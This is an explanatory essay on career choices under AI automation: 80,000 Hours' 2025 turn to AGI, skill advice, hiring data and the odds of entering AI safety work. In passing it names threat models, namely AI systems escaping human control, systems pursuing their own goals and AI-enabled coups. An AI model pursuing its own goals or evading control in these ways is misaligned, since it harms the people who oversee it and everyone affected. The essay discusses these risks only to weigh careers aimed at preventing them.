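# Should people choose careers to withstand AI automation or to influence how AI develops?

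## The two kinds of advice, and 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI in 2025

As AI takes over more paid work, people planning their careers hear two kinds of advice. The first is hedging, which means preparing for automation by learning skills, choosing jobs and building up savings that should hold their value once AI can do much of today's work. The second is to do direct work on AI by taking a job meant to improve how the arrival of very capable AI goes, whether in research, policy, security, communications or operations.

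A student in the last year of an economics degree might have an offer from a consultancy and a place on a three-month fellowship in AI policy, with no guarantee of a job afterwards. The student could ask which option is safer if AI soon does most of what junior analysts do, or which does more good for other people. An option can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A job that no machine will be able to do for twenty years protects the person who holds it, but may have no effect on how AI develops. Someone who spends a year at a small policy group with only short-term grants may do a lot of good and be left with no savings and an unusual CV.

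80,000 Hours, a British careers charity, gives both kinds of advice. Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill started it at Oxford in 2011 and named it after the length of a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Its advice is free, and its biggest funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving. By early 2026, it had advised more than 7,500 people one to one, and over 3,000 had reported significantly changing their career plans because of it. The charity is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important in getting them involved in EA, a larger share than for any other factor.

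Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary widely. AI timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. They matter to career plans because most plans begin with some years of building career capital, which is the skills, connections, credentials and savings that improve a person's later options. Someone who expects AGI in four years has little time to build career capital before it arrives, and even less time to use it.

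### The announcement of March 2025

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, while still writing and interviewing about many others. On 20 March 2025 it narrowed its focus. Writing on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 80000_Hours and Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, committed the charity's "proactive effort" to helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. (The first name is the charity's forum account; Niel Bowerman is its chief executive.)

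80,000 Hours gave three reasons for the change. First, AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Second, people could still influence AGI before laws and norms were in place. Third, 80,000 Hours could help more people do so while there was time. The first two reasons would apply to any organisation that accepted them, but the third is specific to this charity and drew most of the criticism.

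The meaning of "AGI" in the first reason was disputed. The announcement cited a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction site. David Mathers objected that an AI could satisfy the forecast question by passing a couple of benchmarks, assembling a model car and imitating a person in conversation, none of which shows that it could replace an office worker for a month. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy, and explained that the charity internally used a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, under which AGI is a system that does as well as at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system could meet that demanding standard and still be far from able to do every job.

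80,000 Hours has also changed the date it gives for AGI. Its forum post gives "by 2030". The version on its own website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, had the same words until January 2026 and now has "within the next decade". In a footnote there, the charity explains that it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks 2030 to 2035 is more likely, with neither period getting more than half the probability. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) expected AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work "likely by 2040", and noted that it had chosen a conservative date so that the page would age well. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because the charity considers the first two plausible and the third likely.

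After the turn to AGI, the charity would do little or no research on careers outside AI, and readers could expect no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of its podcast, wrote in the thread that about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had been about AI and that the team now expected about 80% to be. The job board would set a higher bar for roles in global health, animal welfare and climate, and rely on outside evaluators to find them. Advising would change least, since advisers already favoured people interested in AI.

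Existing articles and the general career guide stayed online. Staff were to judge a piece of work by how much it helps AI go better, which left room for parts of biosecurity and nuclear security. The charity thought that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involved AGI, but it still did not think that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on it. A commenter called huw, who would probably make a decent AI safety worker, expected the job to "totally fry my nerves". Arden Koehler, who runs the website, replied that this sort of mismatch is part of why the charity makes no blanket recommendation.

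### The objections and the replies

Many commenters welcomed the change. Among those who didn't, the most common complaint was that people would lose a trusted adviser that helped them whatever cause they cared about. Rockwell, in one of the highest-rated comments, was "even excited" about the new direction but wanted it to have a new name and its own organisation, with at least a lean version of the old service continuing as 80,000 Hours. Rockwell argued that thirteen years of refinement, search rankings and public trust are hard to copy, and that smaller projects could not fill the gap quickly.

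Cody Fenwick replied for the charity that it had considered a separate website and might still build one. The harder decision was what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. Koehler added that building an audience for a new site would take time and work, which is a problem if the whole case for the change rests on there being little time.

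Another commenter, Jakob Lohmar, argued that there should be one EA organisation giving advice across causes, that 80,000 Hours was the best candidate, and that it should therefore stay as it was. A commenter called Jason replied that there should be one organisation giving excellent advice on AI careers now, that only 80,000 Hours could do so quickly, and that it should therefore change. If both arguments hold, the choice depends on which kind of advice another organisation could provide sooner. The early signs were mixed. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted advice for all causes to exist but said that his organisation lacked the staff to provide it. He pointed to Probably Good, a smaller careers charity that had just restarted its advising.

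The underlying disagreement was about ethics. zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, argued that putting AI risk above every other cause seems to require longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously, and perhaps "fanaticism", in which tiny chances of vast outcomes outweigh everything else. zdgroff thought a general EA organisation should not rely entirely on those views. Koehler thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without fanaticism, though doing so may require some concern for people who do not exist yet. zdgroff found this reasonable but was not persuaded.

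The second worry was about newcomers. Håkon Harnes pointed out that people often come to effective altruism through global health or animal welfare and reach AI later, if at all. Romain Barbe, for example, had found the charity while looking for ways to do good with his career, and was sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He went on to translate its guide into French, and by the previous year was giving the largest share of his donations to AI. So the narrower site could lose people who would have counted as successes even by the charity's new measure. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser of the University of Chicago's EA group, expected to stop sending students there for advice.

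The staff largely conceded the loss of newcomers. Chana Messinger, who leads the charity's video work, called it "definitely a hit" but thought it worth taking, adding that AI risk no longer feels abstract to many people. Bowerman told NickLaing, another critic, that the charity's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, and that bringing people into EA was never the goal. Koehler later guessed in a comment that the charity would bring in at least slightly fewer people than it otherwise would have. Koehler had already dropped an update of the article on building the EA movement. The survey's 59% figure doesn't show how large the loss is, because it predates the turn.

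Neel Nanda gave a different kind of reply, arguing that if the charity's staff already had strong views about where their advice led, it was better for students to know. Birnbaum had been uneasy about sending people to the charity before March, for just this reason. On that point, the announcement seems to be an improvement even for readers who reject its conclusion.

Others minded how the charity made its decision. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, did not want a public vote, but found it "a bit weird" that the staff's beliefs alone had determined a change likely to shift the whole movement. Jason would have liked more lead time. Messinger said the charity had been discussing the change for more than a year, and Fenwick said it had published its strategy so that others could judge it and coordinate. These replies address a charge of secrecy, but they offer less to anyone who wanted a say,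 because the charity had already decided.

Jason offered a better defence. He argued that the forum and the university groups are close to natural monopolies, so whoever runs them owes something to everyone who depends on them, whereas other organisations can enter careers advice. But the strength of this defence depends on how good those competitors are, which brings back Rockwell's complaint.

Ten days after the announcement, untanglerfish made the most practical suggestion, which was that 80,000 Hours commit publicly to dropping the strategy if the short timelines behind it proved wrong, for instance if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. In the announcement, 80000_Hours and Bowerman had already planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000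 Hours describes itself as cause-neutral and says it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it names no sum, benchmark or date. It now expects AGI some years later than it did at first, yet it has kept the strategy. That may well be right, since AGI in 2033 would still fall well within the careers of the people it advises, but it shows why a critic might want the threshold in writing.

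Harnes asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI stalled. Koehler wrote that it might suffer, and that this outcome would probably be worse for the charity's impact but better for the world.

### Since the turn

80,000 Hours left its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025, and published its review that September. Its staff felt that the new focus had "gone well internally", with more energy and excitement, but warned that keeping the review short had made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. The clearest success was in reaching a large audience. A 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, drew nearly two million views in its first week. There was less evidence that people had changed jobs. 80,000 Hours had run 491 searches for hiring managers since 2023, and knew of 24 hires in which its search had made some difference.

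The charity has also been automating its own work, with uneven results. By mid-2025, a language model had cut the human time needed for a candidate search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. A few months later, 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the end of 2025 reported that the headhunting team was moving its effort back to searches run by people with AI's help, because a few excellent searches for top organisations seemed worth more than many good ones. In August 2026 the charity was hiring someone to improve its candidate database, which had been missing roughly half the people who got the jobs.

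80,000 Hours still includes other causes on its site, but less prominently. As of September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* has a separate heading for AI careers, alongside the general career guide, the podcast and the job board. The menu's list of core problems starts with loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power, and still includes factory farming, global health and climate change. When a forum writer accused the charity of treating its analysis of what does the most good as finished, Koehler answered that it "is not done", and that Bowerman had recently spent several weeks on which AI problems matter most, comparing AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds, and systems that pursue their own goals.

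Todd also rewrote the career guide, which he had self-published in 2016, according to Publishers Weekly. Penguin released the new edition, *80,000 Hours* (2026), on 28 May. It adds a chapter on how AI affects the job market and another arguing that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. Penguin promises readers a plan that is "AI-proof" and fulfils their potential to make a difference, combining the student's two aims. In her notes to an interview with Todd that month, Qureshi (2026) wrote that a new graduate and a senior official can affect very different things today, so each has to weigh the urgency of the risks against their career stage.

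Todd thus tells readers how to stay employable and also tells them to consider working on AI. His critics on the forum mostly accept that AI matters, and he accepts that not everyone should work on it. They disagree about how much weight AI should get against the other things people could do with their careers, and about how soon people have to act.

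## Preparing for automation: which skills should keep their value

Anyone who hedges has to choose skills without knowing how far AI will go. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) argued that this uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because machines will do parts of jobs first, so the next step is the same whether or not they eventually do every job. During that period, people with the right skills should earn more and get more done than they can now. This kind of hedge also carries little risk. For example, an accountant can start learning to direct AI in their current job, and loses little if progress stalls.

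### How partial automation can raise pay

If AI takes over one task in a job, that task becomes cheap, which is bad for anyone whose only skill was doing it. But the finished product becomes cheaper too, and customers may buy more of it. To produce more, firms need more work on the tasks that AI can't do. Those tasks now limit output, so firms will pay more for people who can do them.

Radiology shows how much the tasks AI doesn't do can limit its effect on a job. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of Todd's rewritten 80,000 Hours career guide, cites a study that followed 14 radiologists in Vancouver for a month. They spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, the part of the job AI is good at. If AI cut that time to zero, each radiologist could handle about 57% more work (1 ÷ 0.636). If it only doubled their reading speed, they could handle about 22% more.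 They would still have to talk to patients and confer with colleagues. US employment of radiologists rose by 8% between 2021 and 2023, despite years of predictions that AI would replace them.

Whether firms hire more people depends on demand. If each worker produces 50% more and customers buy 50% more, employment stays the same. If customers buy twice as much, employment rises by a third, and if they buy the same amount as before, it falls by a third. In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd imagined a marketer who would cost $50,000 and bring in only $30,000, so nobody would hire them. If AI raised that revenue to $60,000, hiring the marketer would become profitable, creating a new job.

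### What happened to bank tellers

Todd's main historical example is the bank teller. From the mid-1990s, American banks rapidly installed cash machines, which took over much of the work of handing out cash and accepting deposits. In Todd's account, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Employment peaked in 2008, and then online banking let customers avoid the branch altogether.

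The example goes back to Bessen (2015), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine that gave slightly different numbers. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Urban branches therefore had 93% as many tellers in 2004 as in 1988 (0.65 × 1.43). Using national employment data, Bessen claimed that the number of teller jobs did not decrease as the machines spread. Todd goes further, claiming that it rose for two decades.

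Deregulation, as well as cash machines, encouraged banks to open new branches. *Does Banking Competition Really Increase Credit for All?* (Lynch, 2022) found that when US rules on bank branches were loosened in the 1990s, local markets in deregulated states gained branches as large out-of-state banks moved in. *The Case of the Disappearing Bank Branches*, a research note from Louisiana State University, describes a forty-year expansion, fostered by deregulation, that has reversed since 2010. So tellers kept their jobs partly because the law changed at a good time for them, and today's junior analysts can't count on a similar change.

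Teller employment is still falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects 13% fewer by 2035, as customers deposit cheques by phone and banks close branches. Schickling (2026), the chief economist at the fund manager Vanguard, places AI nearer to the cash-machine phase than to the mobile-banking phase. That may be right for now, but a teller in 1995 could not have worked out from the job's history when the mobile-banking phase would begin.

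Even when automation creates jobs, they can arrive late and at different firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares firms that existed before 1977 with firms that started later, across 84 US industries from 1978 to 1998, and uses patents to measure each industry's exposure to automation. By 1982, if an industry was one standard deviation more exposed, employment at its older firms was lower by about 5% of the industry's 1978 workforce. Newer firms had made up less than one percentage point of that, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. By 1998, newer firms had more than a quarter of the jobs in 66 of the 84 industries. This is a reason for job-seekers to consider young, growing firms, as Todd also recommends.

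### Todd's four tests and six groups of skills

Todd uses four tests to predict which skills will gain value:

- **Is it hard for AI?** Building a company involves judgement calls with no agreed right answer, and the results take years to appear. Developers can't easily train AI on it by trial and error, as they can on maths problems with checkable answers.
- **Does deploying AI require it?** Software engineers now direct several AI agents at once, and some say they can't review the code fast enough, so reviewing has become more valuable. A tailor of bespoke Neapolitan suits has a skill that is hard for AI, but better AI doesn't create any more need for it.
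- **Do people want far more of what it produces?** When ride-hailing apps made taxis cheaper, people took many more rides. Nobody files more tax returns because accountants have become cheaper.
- **Is it slow for others to learn?** Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant is hard to automate, but many people could switch to it, which limits the pay. Electricians who specialise in data centres take longer to train. In Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, electricians earn 37% more than the national average.

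A skill should pass at least two of these tests and already be valuable today. Todd used them in his 2025 article to pick six groups of skills.

| Skill group | Why it should gain value | One way to start |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to solve real problems | Someone has to choose the task, specify it and check the result | Use the best current tools in an existing job |
| Personal effectiveness | Good habits, social skills and fast learning help in any job, including the next one | Study with an AI tutor |
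| Leadership | A manager can get more done with AI agents | Manage a contractor or run a side project |
| Communications and taste | Content gets cheap, while an audience's trust does not | Build a following among a specific group |
| Getting things done in government | Citizens want real people to make decisions | Work for someone who is good at it |
| Complex physical skills | Robots lag behind software, especially in unpredictable places | Apprentice in a growing field |

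He is less sure about coding, applied maths, routine office work, visual design and driving. His top piece of advice is to learn to use AI for real work. Much of his other advice would have been sensible in 2005, which makes it fairly safe to follow but also hard to disprove.

Todd's advice on first jobs is more distinctive. He expects many offices to end up with fewer junior staff and more managers, each overseeing AI agents, but people have usually learned to manage in junior jobs. He therefore advises graduates to "leapfrog" routine entry-level office work if they can, by joining a small, growing organisation that gives new recruits responsibility early, ideally a start-up that applies AI to a real problem. Those who can't find such a post can practise on side projects. He makes a partial exception for strategy consultancies, which may keep hiring juniors to train their future senior staff.

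### What economists advised in 2026

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, was a junior staffer at the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton and chaired it under President Obama. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that AI directed by senior people could do 95% of the junior job, which was mostly short analyses, memos and drafts. The other 5% was accompanying his boss on trips and tasks such as finding him a new tie after a spill. He thinks AI could not do the chair's job, which consists largely of meetings, briefings and testimony to Congress.

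Furman doesn't think seniority protects anyone. Most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, run meetings and build coalitions, and he considers them probably safer than some senior economists at his old council who work mainly at a computer. His comparison improves on Todd's advice to skip entry-level work because it gives graduates something to ask about each job. The student with the consultancy offer could ask whether new analysts meet clients or only email spreadsheets to the people who do.

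Furman told Axios in October that, given the choice, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take today's AI over 20 of the council's staff. Many of his former colleagues disliked the claim, and Irwin (2026) collected their responses in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Furman distinguishes between whether AI could replace junior staff and whether it should, since people like him learned their trade by doing that work.

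In their book *Messy Jobs*, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu also look at how a job's tasks fit together. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports that they think difficulty offers little protection from automation. Computers mastered chess early, even though it is extremely hard for people. In their view, a job is protected by how tightly its tasks depend on each other. Truck drivers often have close to a single task, because other people load the truck and plan the route. A bank's relationship manager, by contrast, researches a client's finances and then uses that knowledge in the meeting, so the bank can't simply hand the research to someone else.

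The three economists are more pessimistic about pay than Todd is. When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it move into the remaining work, and the extra supply of labour lowers pay there. Todd's bottleneck has the opposite effect on pay because it raises demand for the remaining tasks. Whether pay rises or falls depends heavily on how fast newcomers can learn those tasks, so his test of whether a skill is slow to learn probably deserves more weight than its place at the end of his list suggests.

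Garicano also gives a reason to expect change to be slow. He and Paul Heaton studied US police departments that adopted crime-mapping software in the 1990s and 2000s. The software helped departments reduce crime and solve more cases only when they also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders to account.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, doubts that any milestone in an AI lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) urged researchers to build skills that complement AI, along with "agency and taste and judgment". He warned that people who rush to get rich before their skills become worthless may be wasting the best time in history to learn. He and Todd disagree about AI's future but give similar advice about skills, which is some evidence that this part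 of the plan doesn't depend on a forecast.

Policy institutes have mostly directed their advice at governments. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* expects AI's effects to be uneven and favours targeted help that can be adjusted over time. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that governments should act even though the pace of change is uncertain. This fits Todd's view that workers should keep moving towards whatever AI makes scarce, because no job is permanently safe.

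### Young workers in exposed jobs

If Todd is right about entry-level work, the effect should show up in payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

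Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the study's main estimate. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

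The details fit Todd's account quite well. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more, and base pay hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

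Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown since, long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

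Others doubt that AI is to blame. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes graduates' troubles to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. But such a market would hurt young people in every occupation, so it can't by itself explain why those in exposed jobs have done worse. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*, reports that Tania Babina, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, sees no systematic evidence that AI is taking jobs, even though some chief executives have blamed it for layoffs. The Stanford data are consistent with her view for the workforce as a whole. Young applicants to exposed jobs, however, do seem to face a shortage of openings, and not knowing its cause mostly means not knowing how long it will last.

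### What AI can do now

Todd's first test depends on what AI can do, and that has changed a lot since he wrote. In June 2025 he said AI was limited to coding tasks of about an hour, and he used that limit to explain why it had automated so few jobs. By May 2026 he was calling AI very good at multi-hour software tasks. As of December, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also thought AI was weak at new conceptual insights, but it has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. He expected AI to progress fastest where a computer can check the answer, and that explanation has held up better than his examples.

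Todd expects AI to progress more slowly on open-ended work. In the newer chapter for 80,000 Hours, he writes that most real jobs consist of projects that take weeks, have no fixed path and need coordination within a large team. His example is getting shelves installed in an office, which most people would find easy but he judged well beyond the models of the time. If he is right, AI will take over the execution first and leave the judgement to people.

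That division may not last. Todd thinks the length of the tasks AI can complete may be growing by as much as eight times a year. If AI's share of a job grew that fast, it could do 0.5% of the job one year, 4% the next, 32% the year after, and then nearly all of it. A skill that is safe only because AI can't do it yet therefore offers poor protection. Todd expects work to last longer where the law or customers require a person, but he doesn't rely on that. He notes that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but most play a recording because it is much cheaper.

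### Should a graduate learn a trade instead?

Physical work seems safer from automation because the internet holds vast amounts of text but little data on how to move. Todd also estimates that automating all manual work would take around a billion robots, and factories now make only millions. He still advises a student who could enter consulting against becoming a plumber, because consulting pays so much more today. If it pays twice as much, and plumbers' pay rises 5% a year relative to consultants' pay, plumbers would take about 14 years to catch up. Such a student should look for office work that is harder for AI because it involves more management, social skill or messy problems. For someone already torn between college and a trade, he thinks AI has strengthened the case for the trade.

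He has also become less keen on physical skills. They were one of his six groups in 2025, but in the newer chapter he expects most of them only to keep pace with the rest of the economy. The exceptions are trades that AI needs, such as building data centres. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections of job growth to 2034 don't settle the matter, because they depend heavily on demographic trends such as an ageing population.

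The weak point in Todd's argument is that it compares wages, while the Stanford data show a change in hiring. The argument works for a student who already has a consultancy offer, but a classmate who has applied for forty analyst jobs without getting an interview is comparing a plumber's wage with no wage. For people who can't get past the entry level, Todd himself suggests work that depends on physical skill, being there in person or dealing with people.

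## Working directly on AI: the case, the ways in and the odds

A good hedge against automation protects the person who makes it but may change nothing else. An electrician who retrains for data centres earns more, but AI develops much as it would have anyway. Todd's case for working directly on AI rests instead on the good a person can do. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, which draws on evidence up to the end of 2024, he argues that AGI could transform the world and do enormous damage, that few people are working on the risks, and that many of the jobs need no technical training. He adds that someone who tries the work for five years can probably return to their earlier path. He concludes that, if you can help, doing so is probably the most useful thing you can do with your career.

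### How well the premises hold up

The claim about stakes rests partly on measurement and partly on judgement. By the end of 2024, leading models matched human experts on coding and AI-research tasks that took under two hours, and they have improved a great deal since. Todd then relies on judgement, arguing that once AI can do AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, and a century of technological progress might fit into a decade. The dangers he ranks highest are losing control of AI systems, a small group using them to take power, and new biological weapons. He puts no probabilities on these dangers in the primer, and nobody has a way to measure them. His argument can hold even if a catastrophe is unlikely, as long as it is likely enough to be worth preventing.

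The number of people is easier to check. Todd writes that "a few thousand" people work full-time on the risks, and tells readers they could be one of under 10,000. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the EA Forum, found the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. A commenter thought this was a serious undercount because dozens of organisations were missing. Even if the true figure were three times higher, it would still be under 10,000. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd contrasted these thousands with the million or so people who work on making AI more capable. That is good evidence that the risks are neglected, but it doesn't show how much one more person would add, because that depends on whether anyone can employ them.

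Todd also writes that most open positions aren't technical. In his May interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that when the charity asked organisations what staff they most lacked, many named operations, meaning management, accounting, hiring and the other work of running an office. In the 2025 count, about 600 of the 1,100 workers were in technical research, so non-technical work may make up a larger share of vacancies than of existing jobs.

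The five-year trial has the least evidence behind it, and Todd gives no figures for people who tried the work and went back. He reasons that AI will matter a great deal even if it doesn't transform everything, so time spent learning about it shouldn't set anyone back. That seems right for a software engineer who spends the five years on security. It is less obvious for the economics student with the consultancy offer, who might come back in 2031 to find fewer junior posts and many newer graduates applying for them. Todd also warns that anyone who becomes prominent in the field will find that many people think their work deeply wrong, and that thinking about human extinction every day can be overwhelming.

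### How people are told to get in

For people with some work experience (roughly 25 and over), the primer recommends spending 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then applying for jobs. In the May interview, Todd described the process in more detail:

1. Take a crash course, using the charity's reading list and perhaps an introductory course.
2. Pick a broad kind of work, such as operations, policy or research, and some organisations that do it.
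3. Ask people there how someone with your skills could help, and what you should do over the next three months to become a strong candidate.
4. Apply widely, both for jobs and for fellowships, which take people for anything from three months to two years.
5. Use any spare time for a portfolio project that employers can look at, such as a piece of software or a series of blog posts.

People who get an offer should take the best one and reassess after a year or two. Those who don't can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or in another cause, or help from their current job. Todd thinks donors underrate that last option. His example is METR, which measures what AI systems can do and had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. People at the start of their careers should try a round of applications too, but most will need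 to build skills for one to three years first.

Field-building programs bring people into AI safety and AI policy through courses, fellowships or advice. One of them, BlueDot Impact, runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, so a single course is enough to reach the bottom of Todd's range. BlueDot advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from job openings. Someone who follows that advice competes with fewer people but may have to create their own job. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to move into the field.

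Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote the most optimistic guide, which Qureshi recommends in her notes to the interview. He thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months. He also tells readers to send some of their applications to safer jobs outside AI safety, and warns that those without relevant experience may need a year in such a job first. Even a fellowship can take more than three months to start. MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced AI safety researchers, closed applications for its next winter program on 6 September 2026, more than four months before the program begins on 19 January. Someone can become a credible applicant in three months, but starting work will often take longer.

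Career advisers encourage older people to move into AI, but people who have made the switch describe it as difficult. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* (2025), a software engineer close to 50 asked whether to leave AI to the next generation, and the adviser answered that organisations constantly ask for experienced, mid-career people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. Successif, which has advised more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals, tells them to expect obstacles.

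Employers want seniority, but they also want people who know the field's problems, organisations and disagreements. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, found that organisations looking for senior operations staff mostly meet either junior candidates who share their mission or senior candidates who don't. So an experienced manager may gain more from spending 100 hours reading about the field and talking to people in it than from another management qualification.

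### What the odds are

MATS, which publishes the most useful numbers, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. A language model screened out the weakest applications, and about 600 people went on to apply to individual mentors.

Career switchers start behind in MATS's scoring, though MATS says it welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. In the track for experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. If an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they applied for, MATS multiplied the research part by 0.6, so they could score at most 80% of the maximum. MATS encourages people to reapply, and regularly accepts candidates who have applied many times.

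MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its alumni survey gives higher figures, but MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The program accepts only one applicant in 18, so many of its fellows would have succeeded without it, and the 75% reflects selection as well as training.

BlueDot's main figure is harder to interpret. The organization reports that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course, but doesn't explain how it counts them. It trained 3,500 people in 2024, and a quarter of them would be nearly 900. By the forum's count, the whole AI safety field had only about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Either "impactful" covers many jobs outside AI safety, the 25% rate doesn't apply to the 2024 students, or the forum's count is far too low.

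Other programs give totals that can't be turned into odds without knowing how many people tried:

- GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists a record 74 participants in its three-month fellowships on AI governance, with alumni of its programs going to Google DeepMind and the US Senate, among other places.
- High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers, estimates that it supported more than 50 moves in 2025, but doesn't say in its summary how many were into AI.
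- Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, report that their student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles, in what they call an outlier year.

Successif counts more than 400 advising sessions, which says how busy its advisers were and not how many clients found work.

### Is the field recruiting more people than it can employ?

Job-seekers on the EA Forum complain of being told that the world urgently needs them, then finding hundreds of well-qualified people applying for each post. One argued that if the work were that urgent, employers would take imperfect candidates and train them, as technology firms did during the pandemic. A commenter objected that recruiters advertise widely but have few jobs to offer.

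There is good evidence for this complaint, at least for junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. By the forum's count, the field added about 700 full-time workers between 2022 and 2025. That count is probably too low, hiring may have sped up, and some fellows will return to a degree or start a second fellowship. Still, this is a lot of people for a small field to absorb in a year, even though many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

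People who hire in the field reply that impressive credentials often don't match what a particular job needs, and the review supports them. Openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Employers also lack supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors, so organisations pick newcomers who need little help. One good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers.

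These replies explain how a field can have vacancies while rejecting large numbers of applicants. They also support much of the complaint, because a field short of managers should advertise for managers. "We need more people" is fairly good advice for someone who has run a finance team and is willing to learn the subject, but it misleads a 22-year-old who wants to do research. Todd did tell listeners in May that many of the jobs were very competitive.

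AI policy is harder to judge because there is little recent public evidence on hiring. The review found 15 to 20 fellowships, and its rough guess is that they train several hundred people a year. At least a few didn't fill all their places, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and most of the American work is in Washington. A student who already has a policy fellowship place has therefore passed a stage that stops many others, but still isn't certain to get a job afterwards.

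A rejection is also weaker evidence of a candidate's ability than it seems. According to the review, even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, and people screening thousands of applications have little time for each.

### Could the work do harm?

Todd concedes in the primer that it is extremely hard to know whether one's work makes things better or worse. Safety research can speed up AI development. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which researchers developed partly as a safety measure but which also made chatbots far more useful and brought money into the industry. Todd accepts that this happens but argues that AI would be advancing very fast anyway, so a world without safety researchers looks worse. He admits that this argument fails for anyone who thinks advanced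 AI is impossible to control, because on that view only stopping it would help.

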